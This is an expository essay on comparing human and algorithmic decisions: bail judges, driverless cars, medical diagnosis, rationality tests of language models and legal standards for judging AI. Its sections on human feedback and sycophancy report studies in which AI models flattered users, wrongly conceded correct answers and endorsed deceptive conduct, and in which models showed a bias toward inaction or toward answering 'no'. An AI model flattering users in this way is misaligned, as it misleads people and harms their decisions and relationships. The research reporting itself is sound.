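The next step is to set an upper limit on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed a court date if released. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants of one race with clean records, and three of those released miss a court date. A lenient judge who hears similar cases releases 95 of every 100, and six miss one. Even if all five defendants the lenient judge jailed would have missed a date, the total would be at most 11 in 100. So at most eight (11 minus 3) of the 40 defendants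 the strict judge jailed, or 20%, would have missed one.

Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have missed court dates before, and 40% of them miss another. Her cut-off would have to be 20% or lower to justify jailing the people with clean records, and 40% or higher to justify releasing the people with bad ones. No cut-off meets both conditions, so she has misjudged the risks. What she noticed about defendants in court can't explain the inconsistency, because both figures describe people she picked after noticing it.

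Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City's judges made mistakes of this kind. The true share may be higher, because the test catches only judges whose decisions no permitted aims could explain. But a judge who thinks that jail is worse for people with chaotic lives would fail the test without having misjudged any risk. Rambachan tried several versions of the assumption about aims, which makes it less likely that such judges account for all the failures, but no amount of bail data could rule that out.

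The judges made most of their mistakes with very safe and very risky defendants. They treated the two groups as more alike than they were, so they underreacted to the evidence. In the forecasting experiment with a series of past values, people overreacted instead. Rambachan then simulated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who had failed the test.

If the algorithm took over only the judges' decisions at the extremes, where they erred, the results were never worse than the judges' own, and in some simulations they were up to 20% better. He scored each policy by a weighted average of missed court dates and jailing, assuming the worst about any outcomes the data left open. If the algorithm took over all of these judges' decisions, the results depended on how much weight he gave to jailing compared with missed dates, and with some weights they were up to 25% worse. One plausible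 reason is that judges learn something useful in court about defendants whose files suggest neither high nor low risk. Another is that a more sweeping change leaves more outcomes unknown, so assuming the worst lowers its score more.

### When judges overrule an algorithm

Many American courts give judges an algorithm's recommendation and let them overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied how well this works in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first to adopt such a system. Judges there often overruled the algorithm, both to release people and to jail them.

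A judge may disagree with the algorithm about individual defendants, or may just want to release more or fewer people. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm also releases 80%, starting with those it considers safest. The judge is the better predictor if the defendants she releases commit less misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than the algorithm's would. For defendants the algorithm would release but the judge detained, the researchers estimated misconduct from the records of more lenient judges, whose cases were again close to a random selection.

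On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues report that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin to decide which recommendations to overrule. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

This successful tenth are similar to the other judges in demographics, politics and years of experience, though they are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrule the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar files. They differ in how they use information the algorithm doesn't have. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less successful judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

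The less successful judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants, even though that case gave them no information about the defendants in front of them.

Angelova and colleagues call their evidence about the reasons suggestive, and it comes from a single city. Their main result is firmer. It hardly changed when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, or when they analyzed defendants separately by race and age. Rambachan's much lower figure of 20% doesn't contradict it, because he counts judges whose decisions no permitted aims could explain, while Angelova and colleagues count judges whose overrides led to more misconduct than the algorithm's choices would have.

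A court could act on these findings by letting only the successful judges overrule the algorithm. It would first have to track each judge's results for long enough to tell skill from luck, and it might struggle to explain to the other judges why they had lost that power.

### What a fair comparison needs

Not every algorithm predicts better than people do. COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and American courts have used it to assess more than a million defendants. *Psychological AI*, an article on using human psychology to design algorithms, reports that COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

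Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, blame such failures on poor construction. They argue that in almost every application, the data leave out some of what the decision-makers know and some of what they want. They also helped write the New York study, so they are not hostile to algorithms. They think it is easier to fix a badly built algorithm than to improve a judge's decisions. In a 1970s study they cite, New Jersey judges predicted which of 960 defendants would reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those predictions and what had happened was only about 0.2.

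The bail research suggests three conditions for a fair comparison between people and machines:

- Both sides must be pursuing the same outcome. Otherwise a lower score may only reflect a different aim.
- Researchers must be able to observe the result, or at least put limits on it, whichever way the decision goes.
- Both sides must have the same information, or the comparison will reward access to facts as well as good judgement.

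The New York study meets these conditions only approximately. The law settles which outcome counts, but judges may have other aims. Random assignment limits what the missing results could be but doesn't reveal them. The judges saw the defendants in person and had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the algorithm was compared with a judge and a checklist together. The last condition matters less to a court that only needs to choose between a judge and an algorithm, because the court can reasonably let each use whatever information would be available in practice.

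### Driverless cars

Driving comes closer to meeting the conditions. Nearly everyone wants fewer injuries, and a serious crash usually leaves a record whether a person or a computer was driving. The largest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and other Waymo researchers published an analysis of 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel through January 2025.

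The data on Waymo's crashes came from reports that federal regulators require, and the company provided its mileage. The researchers calculated the human crash rate by dividing the number of crashes in police records for the areas where Waymo operates by estimates of how far people drive there. They included only passenger vehicles and the kinds of road that the taxis used, which left out motorways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drove most, since busy streets have more crashes.

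Police never hear about some injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human rate using a government estimate that 32% go unreported. This correction favours Waymo, but it can't explain a large difference. If a fleet's injury rate is 80% below the corrected human rate, it is still 71% below the uncorrected one.

Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury. The last figure is the least certain because it depends on only a few crashes. The study's 56.7 million miles are too few to draw conclusions about deaths. American roads have a little over one death for every 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over that distance.

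The researchers work for the company whose cars they assessed, which is a reason for caution, although outsiders can check the crash reports. The human rate is an average that includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, and people in old cars with worse brakes. Because Waymo's cars beat that average, replacing typical driving with theirs would probably prevent injuries on those streets. The comparison doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, careful person, or settle whether the law should expect them to.

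### Doctors and language models

Tests of medical AI have often used exam questions or published case reports, which somebody has already tidied up. Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues included a more realistic test in the 2025 version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They randomly selected fewer than 80 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital and gave the written records, as they stood at the time, to two experienced doctors and to o1, a language model OpenAI released in 2024.

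The AI model o1 and two doctors each suggested diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission to the hospital. Other doctors scored the suggestions without knowing who had made them. On arrival, when the records contained the least information, o1 named the correct diagnosis or something very close to it for about two-thirds of the patients, while the two doctors did so for about half. The gap narrowed as more information came in.

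Giving the doctors and the model the same records made the comparison fair in one sense, but it removed much of what doctors normally rely on, since they couldn't see how ill a patient looked or ask another question. The model relied on notes that nurses and doctors had written after seeing and questioning the patients. The result is therefore better evidence about reasoning from records than about who should run an emergency department, and two doctors are too few to represent the profession.

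Diagnostic accuracy is also only part of how well a doctor treats patients. An emergency doctor may care more about ruling out an illness that could soon kill the patient than about naming the most likely one. If so, she could score lower on diagnosis and still treat her patients better. To find out, researchers would have to track what happened to patients after each kind of advice.

The saver's pension has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The missing outcomes are easy to fill in, because market prices show what her shares would have been worth if she had kept them, and her agent could have the same information about the market as she does. But no law makes the size of the pension the only thing that counts. If she sold partly so that she could sleep, comparing final balances would measure what selling cost her but leave out that benefit.

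## Are language models more rational than people?

The saver has to wait for the market's results to find out whether her agent invests better than she does. A consistency test doesn't depend on outcomes, so researchers can give it to a language model as easily as to a person. In 2023 Yiting Chen and three colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide budgets between two goods in problems about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Andrews reports that its average consistency scores were above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. The Dutch adults whom Choi and colleagues tested averaged 0.881.

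A score that high can't be luck. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* describes a similar test, in which participants divide money between themselves and someone else. On that test, 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random averaged only 0.60. But a perfect score doesn't require sensible choices, or even much thought. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that when worms ate two kinds of bacteria under seven different budgets, their average choices contained no contradictions.

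Using only two goods also leaves fewer ways to be inconsistent. With three or more goods, a person's purchases can imply that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if no two purchases contradict each other directly. With two goods, any such cycle must include a direct contradiction. GPT-3.5 also faced fairly few budgets, and Andrews thinks richer tests, which cost little to run on a model, would be more demanding. GPT-3.5's consistency was somewhat fragile too. Chen and colleagues found that its scores depended on how they worded the choices, and Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made them substantially less consistent.

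### Sensible about money, distracted by the menu

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran six tests on twelve models available in June 2026, ranging from older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, to recent ones such as Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each model chose between investment portfolios and had to answer with a single letter. It was given only each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies.

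A language model gives every possible next word a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. At the setting Buchanan and Foster used, the odds of answering A over B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp(u(A) − u(B))

where u(A) and u(B) are the two scores. This is the formula for noisy rationality with β at 1. An observer has to infer a person's utilities from her choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly from the seven models whose inner workings are public. For most questions to the other five, they asked repeatedly and counted the answers.

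| Test | What a perfectly consistent model would do | Scores of the twelve models (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear improvement | Prefer a higher return with less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Gradual change | Pass through a point of indifference as one portfolio slowly improves | 1.00 for all |
| Circles | Never prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Valid answers | Reply only with one of the letters on offer | 0.76 to 1.00 |
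| Identical portfolios | Choose each letter half the time | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Irrelevant option | Keep the same odds between A and B when a worse C appears | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models handled return and risk sensibly but reacted to features of the menu that should not matter. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster note that this does no harm by itself, since the user gets the same portfolio either way. The preference for one letter could matter when two different portfolios are close in value.

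The good scores for return and risk also depend on a correction that a user who asks only once doesn't get. The researchers presented each pair twice, swapping the letters the second time, and averaged out the effect of position. Suppose a model's scores favour one portfolio by 1 but also add 2 to whichever portfolio has the letter A. If the favoured portfolio is B, it loses by 1, and the model will pick A 73% of the time. After the swap, the favoured portfolio wins by 3. The average of the two results is the correct preference of 1.

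To test the effect of an irrelevant option, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two. GPT-4o scored 0.30, which corresponds to the odds between the original two changing by a factor of about 5.6, enough to turn an even split into 85 to 15. They conclude that the models' rankings are relatively stable but the strength of their preferences is not. They tested no people, so the study can't show whether a person would do better at the same task.

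All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude by fitting the formula

value = μ − k(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and k is the penalty for risk. Their estimates of k ranged from about 0.003 for one of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3, made by Mistral. Suppose portfolio A returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. With k at 0.003, A is worth 5.6 and B is worth 7.9, so the model should pick B. With k at 0.011, A is worth 4.5 and B is worth −3.1, so it should pick A. If the saver tells her agent only to invest sensibly, how much risk she ends up with may depend on which company's model it uses.

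Single-letter answers resemble snap judgements, but the leading models of 2026 usually reason at length before they answer. Andrews summarises several studies on whether reasoning helps. Tak and others (2026) found that models often violate the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, but much less with extra reasoning. Paleka and others (2025) asked models to forecast logically related events and found substantial contradictions even with extended reasoning. The more consistent models were also more accurate, so consistency was at least some evidence of competence.

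Larger models may also be more coherent, though researchers disagree about how much. Andrews reports that Mazeika and others (2025) found that large models mostly act as expected utility theory requires, while Ajayi and others (2026) found a good deal of incoherence in a later stress test. He also cites a study in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices. A model might, for example, put the chance of a market fall at 20% and then invest as if it were 50%.

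### Human tastes, better forecasts

Bini and colleagues compared models with people more directly. They gave twelve models sixteen classic psychology questions, including the pair about receiving 1,000 or 2,000. Six tested preferences, such as attitudes to losses, delays and unknown odds. The other ten tested beliefs, for example whether a model neglects base rates or commits the gambler's fallacy. Each model answered every question 100 times. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that people most often give) or neither.

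The researchers tested an older model, a newer large model and a newer small model from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. For each large model, this table counts the questions on which at least half of its answers were of the given kind. It leaves out one question on which GPT-4's answers split almost evenly.

| Large model | Preferences: rational (of 6) | Preferences: human-like (of 6) | Beliefs: rational (of 10) |
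|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Across the four families, newer models were significantly more human-like about preferences and more rational about beliefs. Larger models were also significantly more rational about beliefs and less rational about preferences. They gave more human-like answers about preferences too, but that difference could have been due to chance. For example, the older Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one of the preference questions, compared with three for the small Claude 3 Haiku and four for the large Claude 3 Opus. On beliefs, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two questions right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

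The models may have been trained on textbooks that contain the belief questions and their correct answers. So Bini and colleagues also used the forecasting task in which people expect too much of a high or low value to carry over to the next period, with 600 new series that no model could have memorised. The small models made the same mistake as people, while the three large models tested forecast the next value almost correctly. But the large models also made the mistake when they had to forecast five periods ahead. Giving them an explanation of how the series worked made their short-term forecasts worse, although the same information had made no difference to people.

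In another task, each model looked at price charts for 1,000 shares and decided how much to invest in each. Larger models' decisions depended more than smaller models' on how much a chart drew the eye to particular days' returns, which also influences people. An agent that reads the saver's charts might therefore react as she does to a chart that makes a fall look dramatic.

The preference results need careful interpretation because the researchers defined a rational answer more narrowly than expected utility theory does. In the question about 1,000 and 2,000, they counted only choosing the safe option in both cases as rational. Someone who likes risk and gambles in both cases is just as consistent, but the researchers classed that answer as neither rational nor human-like. All four large models gave the human-like answer every time to a question about unknown odds, but those answers may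 not be mistakes, since some decision theorists defend caution about unknown odds. With only six questions, one disputed norm noticeably affects the overall results.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* that language models are highly rational overall and more cooperative than people, but such findings can depend heavily on the choice of norm. In some of their games, a model scores higher for defecting against its partner, because that is the theoretical equilibrium, while in others it scores higher for cooperating. Their benchmark also includes questionnaires that ask a model how it manages its emotions and whether it enjoys thinking, but a model can give flattering answers to these and still make bad decisions, such as choosing a poor pension.

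Bini and colleagues tried to remove models' biases by telling them to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. Adding a step-by-step procedure for calculating expected utility gave no further improvement on the three questions where they tried it. When they gave the models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points.

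All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Buchanan and Foster tested later models but described every portfolio in the same way, so their results can't show whether newer models still respond differently when options are worded as gains rather than losses.

### What models expect people to choose

An agent that serves the saver must also predict her choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict a person's decision in each of 9,831 choices between gambles. At least 15 people had already made each choice.

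When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict which gambles people would choose, its predictions had a 0.94 correlation with always picking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's choices had only a 0.48 correlation with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions matched people's choices less well, at 0.61, and the best of the five models reached 0.64. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but still matched people's choices poorly, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

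Liu and colleagues define rational choice as maximising the average payout in money, which expected utility theory does not require. Suppose someone can choose between £40 for certain and a coin flip that pays £100 or nothing. The flip pays £50 on average, but a careful person who needs the money may reasonably take the £40. The experiment therefore exaggerates how irrational people are. It still shows that the models were wrong about what people would choose, whatever people's reasons.

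Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse problem of inferring a person's preferences from her choices. Someone who picks one sweet over a bag of two others probably likes it more than someone who picks it over a single sweet. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, and the researchers used the comparisons to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked the sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings and at 0.95 with those of a formal model that assumes the chooser is rational. When the objects were electric shocks, GPT-4o's ranking agreed less with the formal model (0.74 at best) but still fairly closely with people's rankings (0.87).

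People seem to make the same assumption. Their own choices depart from the rational model, but they interpret other people's choices as if those people were rational. A language model that interprets people this way will seem perceptive to its users even when it is wrong about them.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, made better predictions in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment when it had information about the individual.

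### How human feedback could pass on a bias

Biases could enter a model through the text it learns from, or through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that human raters prefer. RLHF usually has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score so that the answers raters prefer tend to score higher.
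3. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before.

The reward model usually uses the same formula as noisy rationality, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 60% of the time. The flattering answer's fitted score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Raters' random mistakes shrink such gaps without favouring either answer, but an error that most raters share becomes part of the reward.

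Training can then make the model more biased than its raters. In the standard version of this method, ideal training multiplies the original odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.41/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for changing the model's behaviour. If the model starts with even odds and λ is 1, it ends up flattering 60% of the time, the same rate at which the raters prefer the flattering answer. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58, and the model flatters 98% of the time.

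This shows how RLHF could produce human-like biases, but not that it did so in any particular model. Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF partly explains why newer and larger models have more human-like preferences, and that more training data and computing power made the models' beliefs more accurate. They tested neither idea. Liu and colleagues suggest that raters may reward what they expect from a machine rather than what they would do themselves. If raters expect a machine to be logical, RLHF would make a model's preferences less human-like, the opposite of what Bini and colleagues propose.

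A study of moral choices gives some more direct evidence about the cause. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several language models 22 moral dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing even when acting would have had better results. In a follow-up, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might say "no" both when a user asks whether to report a colleague and when she asks whether to keep quiet. People didn't share this tendency, so the models cannot simply have copied it from them.

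Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. The training can include written examples and rules as well as human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show whether RLHF, which uses the ratings, is responsible. A developer who wants a cautious assistant might give it an omission bias even if none of the raters had one.

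### Telling users what they want to hear

Researchers have better evidence that ratings encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants, partly by replying to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. All five models are now out of date, but the study also examined about 15,000 comparisons by human raters. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would prefer.

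Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began, so the model had probably learned part of this behavior from earlier training rather than from ratings. Some types of sycophancy then increased during reinforcement learning. This can happen even if raters don't like flattery, because they may be unable to check a confident answer or may share a user's mistaken opinion.

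In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with users so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in advice about personal matters. The eleven models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got sycophantic advice about a conflict became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated that advice higher in quality and said they were more willing to use the model again. Training a model on these ratings would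 therefore reward advice that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

### Inheriting a taste and inheriting a mistake

A person's beliefs can be factually wrong, but her utilities usually can't. An agent that adopts her utilities pursues her aims, but it may defeat those aims if it also adopts her false beliefs.

Suppose the saver's shares will either rise or fall by £10 next month, and she minds losses 2.25 times as much as she enjoys gains. She expects falls to continue, so she puts the chance of a rise at only 50%. The table gives the value of holding the shares when the true chance of a rise is 75% and when it is 65%, compared with 0 for selling.

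| What the agent uses | True chance of a rise is 75% | True chance of a rise is 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitude to losses and the true chance | 1.9, so it holds | −1.4, so it sells |
| Equal weight for losses and gains, and the true chance | 5, so it holds | 3, so it holds |
| Her attitude to losses and her own forecast | −6.3, so it sells | −6.3, so it sells |

At 65%, the agent that shares her attitude to losses sells. It gives up some money on average to spare her a risk she minds more than the money. An agent that ignored this attitude would hold and probably leave her richer, but by her own standards it would have taken a bad gamble. At 75%, the agent that copies her forecast sells, even though her attitude to losses would make her want it to hold if she knew the true chance.

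A model with human-like preferences and accurate beliefs, the split that Bini and colleagues found, may still not suit an individual saver. A model that learns from thousands of raters picks up something like their typical preferences, and few people have all the typical attitudes to risk. If the saver minds losses less than most people, an agent with average human preferences will sell too often for her. Buchanan and Foster showed that developers could, in principle, train a model to follow a particular attitude to risk. They retrained one of Meta's small Llama models to follow two chosen attitudes, one nearly neutral and one more cautious, and its choices matched both closely. Someone would still have to find out which attitude the saver has.

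Some human-like preferences, such as choosing differently when only the wording changes, are also not tastes that anyone would want an agent to inherit.

An agent's accurate beliefs do a customer little good if it won't express them. A sycophantic model might forecast the market well when asked a neutral question, but still agree with a frightened customer that prices are bound to keep falling. Bini and colleagues would not have detected this, because their questions didn't include a worried customer's opinion.

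## Which standard should an AI decision be held to?

If a frightened saver tells an AI agent to sell her investments, selling respects her choice, but refusing may be what a good adviser would do. Whether the agent decides well depends on the standard used to judge it. There are at least six possible standards: what the average person would do, what a competent professional would do, what the affected person chooses, what she would want if informed, what she endorses afterwards, and what the norms of the AI system's role require. Courts and legislators have long experience with versions of most of them.

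### The average driver and the careful one

The average person is a good standard when only people's judgement makes an answer right. If most people find a remark rude, for example, it is hard to see what could prove them wrong. A tester who uses this standard needs answers from real people and a record of how much they disagree. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, found that some well-known AI tests lack this evidence. They gave 117 people items from nine tests on topics such as irony, humour and moral permissibility. Each item had one official answer, and people agreed with it only 69.7% of the time on average. One test labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

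When a question has a right answer, the average human answer still reflects the errors most people share. For example, a system required to match the Harvard doctors' most common answer about a positive test would have to give a wrong answer.

For a similar reason, British law on driverless cars doesn't use the average driver as its standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles. The statement aims to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads safer with them than without them. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on a draft of the statement, explains that the average driver is a lower standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

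The average driver could crash much more often than an attentive one. Suppose attentive drivers drive 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while impaired and distracted drivers drive the rest and have ten per million. The average is then 1.9 crashes per million miles. A driverless car that had 1.5 crashes per million miles would crash 21% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than an attentive one. If such cars replaced only attentive drivers, there would be more crashes.

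Crash statistics don't separate out careful and competent drivers, so regulators have to construct that benchmark. Under the draft, any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. The draft also relies on behaviour that examiners can test, such as how well a vehicle anticipates hazards. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target for crashes because British deployments will be too small for some years to show whether a vehicle has met one. A vehicle could behave well in every test and still crash more than expected, so the Act's requirement to monitor results every year is important.

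The standard does not yet apply to any car. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027. Self-driving taxis began carrying passengers in London in September 2026, but with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

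### When a whole profession is wrong

Courts often decide whether a professional was negligent by comparing their conduct with that of other professionals, who have training and experience that the average person lacks. Since a 1957 case, English courts have asked whether a doctor's treatment followed a practice that a responsible body of other doctors would accept. This test is practical because other doctors can say what they would have done with the same information, so the court does not need to know what would have happened under a different treatment.

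But everyone in a profession may share a bad habit. In March 1928, two American tugboats lost barges in a storm that their captains could have avoided if they had received weather reports by radio. Hardly any tug owners supplied working radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, an AI company that defends its pension agent by pointing to what most advisers do should also have to show that the practice works.

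Professionals also disagree with each other, as the insurance underwriters did, so a tester needs several professionals' judgements of each case and evidence of how their decisions turn out.

Trustees, who look after property for other people, must meet a version of the professional standard that fits the saver's case well. In England, the Trustee Act 2000 requires reasonable care and skill, and more of both from a trustee who has or claims special expertise. Trustees must also consider whether an investment suits the trust and whether to diversify. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, a court must judge an investment as part of the whole portfolio and by the facts at the time of the decision.

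Trustees also owe the loyalty that Erickson wants to require of AI systems. In a 1984 case about the mineworkers' pension fund, an English judge held that trustees must put aside their own political views, and that the beneficiaries' best interests are normally their best financial interests. That presumption is sensible for a fund with thousands of members, because the trustees cannot know what else each member wants. An agent acting for one saver could find out what else that person wants, such as peace of mind.

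### Did the judges err, or the model?

In 2025 the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran published an experiment in which a language model's decisions differed from those of experienced judges. They repeated an earlier study in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave about thirty American federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether a weak precedent (an earlier decision by another court) supported the conviction and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant.

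Sympathy influenced the judges, while the precedent had no detectable effect on them. When Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had responded much like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

If the judges are the benchmark, the model erred. In *Human Realignment*, a study of language models as aids to legal decisions, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) instead base the standard on the judge's role. Judges must apply the law that legislators and earlier courts have made, regardless of what the judges themselves or most other people think is right. By that standard, the judges erred when a defendant's likeability affected whether they upheld his conviction.

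It is less clear that the judges erred about the precedent. A judge may reasonably give little weight to a weak precedent, so the model might have followed it too closely. Finding out would require establishing how much weight the precedent deserved, and good lawyers could disagree about that.

These judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character, so the judges either concealed what had moved them or did not know. This weakens the defence that their sympathy softened rules that would otherwise be too harsh. Mercy is usually shown in the sentence, and a judge who shows it openly gives reasons that a higher court can review.

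The experiment does not show that language models reliably apply the law. Engel and colleagues gave three older OpenAI models 41 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. GPT-4 nearly always favoured saving the larger number, and it essentially ignored an instruction not to trade human lives against each other. German constitutional law also forbids such trade-offs. The country's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the government shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. A German judge who relied on GPT-4 could therefore have received advice based on a principle that her constitution rejects. A later model, o3-mini, followed the instruction.

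### Her choice, or what she would have chosen?

Medical law gives great weight to the choice of the person affected. In England and Wales, an adult who can understand and weigh the relevant information may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision alone does not show that she lacks this ability. The case for the rule is that she has to live with the result and knows things about her life that nobody else does. If doctors could overrule every choice they thought unwise, she could refuse treatment only when they thought refusal was reasonable.

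This standard also needs relatively little evidence. A doctor has to know what the patient decided, that she understood it, and that nobody deceived or pressured her. But a choice can meet all these conditions and still depend on how the doctor described the options. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. In one part of the study, 18% of those who read the results as survival rates chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the same results as death rates.

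When a patient is unconscious, the law has two tests for making decisions on her behalf. The decision can be based on her best interests or, under substituted judgement, on what she would have decided. The New Jersey Supreme Court used reasoning like substituted judgement in 1976 in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose father wanted doctors to switch off her ventilator. The court allowed her family and guardian to judge what she would have wanted.

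The two tests are more similar than they sound. In England, anyone applying the best-interests test must consider the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values, and in 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that the test's purpose is to consider matters from the patient's point of view. The two tests can still conflict, for example when the patient would have chosen something that did her no good.

Substituted judgement resembles the informed-preference standard, and its weakness is that it is hard to know what a patient would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in various situations and their relatives or other representatives tried to predict the answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. Representatives chosen by the patients did no better. Another study found that people's predictions were biased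 towards what they would want for themselves. An AI system could make a similar mistake by assuming that a patient wants what the people it learned from typically want. Even perfect evidence might not be enough, because an informed person may have no settled preference, as Joe's choice between cake and fruit suggested.

When a patient can still decide, it is easier to inform her than to work out what she would want if informed. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled in favour of Nadine Montgomery, whose baby was badly injured at birth. Her doctor had not told her that, because of her diabetes, there was about a one in ten chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. The court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would think significant. English and Scottish doctors may not skip this step by deciding for the patient what she would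 have said. Similarly, guessing what a user wants is much harder to justify when an AI system can talk to her than when it has only her click history.

### Asking her afterwards

An agent could also aim for decisions that the person will endorse later. By then she has lived with the result, and any panic or temptation she felt at the time has passed. Someone who complained about automatic pension contributions at 30 may be grateful for them at 65, and her gratitude seems like better evidence of her interests than her earlier complaints.

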